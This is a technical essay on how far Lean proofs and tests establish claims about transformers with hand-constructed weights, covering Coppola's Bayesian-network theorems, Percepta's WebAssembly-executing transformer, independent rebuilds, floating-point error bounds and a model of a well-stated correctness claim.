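Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. This removes almost all doubt about the deduction. But people write the definitions, and Lean can't check whether the "transformer" in a proof file behaves like the one running on a server.

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, gives Lean-checked theorems about transformers with sigmoid units, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1. One theorem provides explicit weights for belief propagation, a method of combining evidence. If two independent sources give a statement probabilities $m_0$ and $m_1$, and it was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the combined probability is

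$$\frac{m_0 m_1}{m_0 m_1 + (1-m_0)(1-m_1)}$$

Two sources at 0.8 each combine to give 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the connections in a knowledge base form a tree, with no loops, the network computes the exact probability of every statement in it. Coppola calls this result "No Hallucination on Grounded Trees".

The paper uses "hallucinate" in a special sense, to mean giving a probability that differs from the one that is correct according to the declared knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base lists two reports as independent, but one reporter copied the other. The second report adds no evidence, so the right probability is 0.8. The network still returns 0.94, but the theorem holds because 0.94 is correct according to the knowledge base.

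Another theorem states that a sigmoid transformer that gives exact probabilities must have these particular weights. This can be true of the simple unit $\sigma(w_0 \operatorname{logit}(m_0) + w_1 \operatorname{logit}(m_1) + b)$, where $\operatorname{logit}(m) = \ln\frac{m}{1-m}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse, because only $w_0 = w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$ reproduce the formula above. The usual feed-forward step with a hidden layer has no such unique weights, because swapping two hidden units and their connections gives different matrices that compute the same function. A reader has to check which layer the Lean file defines to know what the theorem rules out.

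A proof checker cannot verify some conclusions at all. Coppola states in the abstract that scaling cannot fix hallucination, and adds "Formally verified in Lean." The verified theorem is that a machine with $n$ states can sort inputs into at most $n^n$ classes. To apply this to language models, Coppola also needs the premise that, without a finite verifier, there is no fact about whether a model's answers are correct. That premise is philosophical, and people can reject it without finding any fault in the proof.

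A machine-checked proof still lets readers skip the deduction and spend their time on the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter.

### Why people test what they have proved

Brösamle and Eckstein prove that their transformers simulate Turing machines. Their proof divides each vector into registers, which hold binary numbers such as a position on the tape, and flags, which hold yes-or-no values. They implement the same registers and flags in a Python program that can compile any Turing machine into a PyTorch transformer. They also test the transformers by compiling random machines and checking that the transformers' results were right.

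A proof of this kind contains many small details, such as which bit of a counter changes when the tape head moves. If one of them were off by one, almost every run would probably go wrong, and testing the construction on a handful of random machines would expose the mistake. Testing also checks the code, which the written proof does not cover.

Random machines are less useful for finding rare faults. Many random Turing machines stop after a few steps or never stop. Even a test with 10,000 random machine-input pairs might therefore include few runs that come close to the time limit, where a counter one bit too short would first cause errors.

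Coppola also reports experiments, and calls the proof checker and the experiments "two independent witnesses". In the experiments, transformers trained from scratch matched the exact probabilities to three decimal places on new examples. This is evidence about what training produces, but it's a poor check of the theorem about explicit weights, because those weights could be wrong even if training produced good ones. Running the explicit weights would be a better test.

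### Percepta's computer inside a transformer

On 11 March 2026, Percepta published *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, by Christos Tzamos and others at the company. They had built a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that compilers can translate C into. The prompt contains the program, and the transformer writes out each step of running it. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3, then 5, then 8. Each number takes four tokens, one per byte, and a fifth token records the change to the stack, the pile of numbers that WebAssembly instructions work on.

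Tzamos reports that a Sudoku solver running in this transformer solved every benchmark puzzle correctly, and solved a famously hard one in under three minutes. Tzamos describes the guarantee as universal: "if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution is correct as well."

A good interpreter executes a faulty solver just as faithfully as a correct one. The guarantee therefore depends on a more general statement. For every program $p$ and input $x$ in the domain,

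$$\text{the steps that the transformer writes} = \text{the steps that WebAssembly prescribes for } p \text{ and } x$$

If this is true, a correct solver gives correct Sudoku solutions. The post explains the main ideas behind the design but does not prove this statement.

It also left the first question open. It describes an architecture with seven layers, vectors of 36 numbers and 18 heads per layer, but includes neither the weights nor the code that produced them. It was unclear whether the weights were learned or constructed, because Tzamos writes that "the model learns an interpreter" and in the next sentence mentions "compilation machinery" for generating the weights.

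Percepta has since answered this with transformer-vm, a public repository that compiles programs directly into transformer weights and was last updated on 25 March 2026. *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, an outside developer's translation to another machine-learning library, shows what the release contains. The port's first version lists a graph of the computation, an exact evaluator for that graph, a separate reference interpreter and a file that constructs the weights. A later version also constructs the weights and can compare its results with those of the original. Percepta also published a second post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*. PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights* summarises it as an account of how programs become weights.

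WebAssembly has an official formal definition, so the specification can be exact. The domain is harder to define. Tzamos writes of "arbitrary C code" and millions of steps, but a theorem would need a list of supported instructions, a memory size and a maximum length.

The post also describes three versions of attention:

- The PyTorch code in the post uses the library's standard attention, which is softmax.
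- In the text, Tzamos explains that the construction uses hard attention and averages ties.
- For speed, the decoder doesn't score every earlier position. Each key has only two numbers, so it is a point in a plane, and the best match for a query is the point farthest in one direction. A suitable data structure finds that point in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

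In exact arithmetic, the fast search finds the same position as hard attention. In floating point, both round, so their agreement would need a separate proof. Softmax needs a further argument about margins.

The number format matters for memory lookups, because in float32 the quadratic score is guaranteed to pick the right address only up to 4,096. It also matters for running totals. To keep track of the stack depth, a head gives all $t$ positions so far equal attention, which produces an average, and the network multiplies the average by $t$. If every change is at most 1 in size, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in the average is about $t \cdot 2^{-24}$ in float32. After the multiplication it is about $t^2 \cdot 2^{-24}$, and rounding to the nearest whole number is sure to work only if

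$$t^2 \cdot 2^{-24} < \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or } t < 2{,}897$$

In float64 the same argument covers about 67 million tokens. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the worst case, and a decoder could avoid them by storing the total as a whole number. But a proof for runs of millions of steps would have to specify how the software computes the total.

### What the independent rebuild confirmed

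austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* is the most detailed outside check. It describes how a software architect and an AI agent rebuilt the design from the post in a day and a half, and it was published before they had seen any of Percepta's code. Their transformer has 12 instructions, including addition, subtraction and conditional jumps, and uses 964 compiled parameters and five active attention heads. They tested it on programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication by repeated addition, powers of two, sums and parity. On every program, its output matched that of an ordinary interpreter token for token.

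The rebuild confirms that the quadratic lookup works in practice, that several such heads can share one network, and that constructed weights are enough to run loops and branches. The pair also tried training a transformer for the same job. It learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably. At best, 39 of 50 runs had no errors. This is one reason it matters whether Percepta's weights were learned or constructed.

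The results are weaker evidence about Percepta's own transformer, because WebAssembly has about 200 instructions and the rebuild used different weights and much simpler programs. For some purposes, the rebuild also read the previous position instead of multiplying an average by $t$, because this was simpler, so its tests provide little evidence about that calculation over long runs. If the same people wrote the transformer and the interpreter, a misunderstanding could also affect both sides of a comparison.

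oaustegard's *llm-as-computer* has since grown, and now lists 55 instructions and a run of 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds. That is 14 nanoseconds per step, or about 50 clock cycles on a typical processor. Even a small transformer would have very little time to multiply its matrices and search its memory, so anyone relying on this version would want to know whether it performs the transformer's full calculation or a shortcut that gives the same results.

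austegard.com concludes that Percepta's core claim is "validated" and that only engineering separates the rebuild from the original. For the claim that such a computer can exist inside a transformer, that seems fair. The universal guarantee is a stronger claim, and neither the March post nor the tests prove it. Percepta's released code makes a proof more feasible, since people can now examine the weights for each instruction, show that every step is right, and extend the result to whole programs by induction.

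### Where the work is done

A constructed network can pass every test even if other software does much of the computation. eastlondoner's *WASM Interpreter Transformer* presents another transformer inspired by Percepta's post. A compiler set all of its roughly 316,000 parameters, and it passes all 115 of its test programs. But a separate analysis computes different positional encodings for each program before the run, and these contain information such as where each local variable gets its value and how memory addresses correspond.

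Let $p$ be the program and $A(p)$ the result of the analysis. The transformer then computes

$$f_w\big(p, A(p)\big)$$

A perfect score shows that the combination of $f_w$ and $A$ works. At the extreme, $A$ could run the whole program and put the answer in the encodings, so the transformer would only have to copy it. eastlondoner states that the encodings contain no values from the run and that all the actual computation happens in the transformer.

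How work is divided between the network and the encodings can change without affecting the test score. An earlier version of *WASM Interpreter Transformer* passed all 50 of its tests. In that version, the developer had just made the network calculate stack depth, which the encodings had previously supplied.

To find out which computation the transformer does itself, a reader can list every input it receives besides the program's tokens and check whether each could be calculated without running the program. An instruction's number is easy to calculate. So is the source of a variable's value in a program without jumps, because it is the last earlier instruction that wrote to that variable. But if a program reads a number $k$ from the user and then looks up the $k$-th entry in a list, nobody can know the address before the run. Either such programs are outside the domain, or the transformer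 has to find the address during the run. eastlondoner describes both an attention head that matches memory addresses and encodings that contain address mappings, so a reader would have to inspect the code to see which part of the lookup each one does.

An experiment can also show what the analysis contributed, by replacing the special encodings with the same general ones for every program and seeing which tests then fail. AdderBoard's rule that the code around a network must be generic serves a similar purpose.

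eastlondoner's transformer also gets help during a run. Its encodings repeat on each pass through a loop, up to 256 times, and an external table holds the contents of files. These may be reasonable choices, but a claim about the transformer should mention them.

In the project *llm provable computer*, a run comes with a STARK, a cryptographic proof that lets others check a computation without repeating it. According to the project's documentation, the proof covers the ordinary execution of the instructions, and separate checks compare that execution with the transformer's. A user therefore gets a proof that the program ran correctly, but only test evidence that the transformer's execution matched.

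### When a plain program is enough

An ordinary program may be a better choice than even a fully proved transformer. Percepta's transformer produces a little over 30,000 tokens per second and needs at most five per instruction, so it executes at least 6,000 instructions per second, while an ordinary processor executes billions. The hard Sudoku took up to about 5 million tokens, or between one and five million instructions, which a normal WebAssembly program would execute in a few milliseconds. That program would also be easier to read, test and prove correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that for a stand-alone rule "the program itself is simpler."

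A constructed network can be useful when the product has to be a network, for example because the hardware runs nothing else or because a model combines learned and exact parts. Researchers can also test interpretability methods on constructed networks, such as those Tracr produces.

Tzamos argues that a model that hands calculations to a tool still can't compute, much as building aeroplanes didn't enable humans to fly. On this view, the calculation belongs inside the model, where every step is visible. But an ordinary interpreter can also record every step. And weights constructed inside a model are as separate from what the model has learned as an outside tool is, until someone connects them to the learned weights.

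As austegard.com points out, gradients could pass through a program inside the weights, so a model could learn which numbers to feed into it. This is the most interesting argument for the approach, since an outside tool normally blocks gradients. However, the features that make a constructed computer exact also remove much of this signal. A hard-attention lookup of address 7 returns the same value even if the query is slightly off, so the gradient with respect to the address is zero, even when address 8 would have been better. Restoring values to exact bits and choosing the highest logit produce zero gradients for the same reason.

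Gradients can still flow through the stored values, and softer attention would let some flow through the addresses too, but the computation would then be less exact. Anyone who justifies a constructed network by saying that gradients can flow through it should therefore show that training through it works better than training a model to call the plain program.

### A well-formed claim

For the day-of-week network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a complete claim could read as follows:

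> The network in this file, identified by its cryptographic hash, gives the correct Gregorian weekday for each of the 292,194 dates from 1 January 1600 to 31 December 2399. Its answer is the weekday with the highest output. The claim holds in float32 with rounding to the nearest number, for any order of additions, but not under TF32, automatic conversion to 16-bit formats or fast-math options. The attached program ran these weights on every date, and a theorem shows that no rounding occurs in float32 for any of them. The calling software must reject anything that is not a real date in this range.
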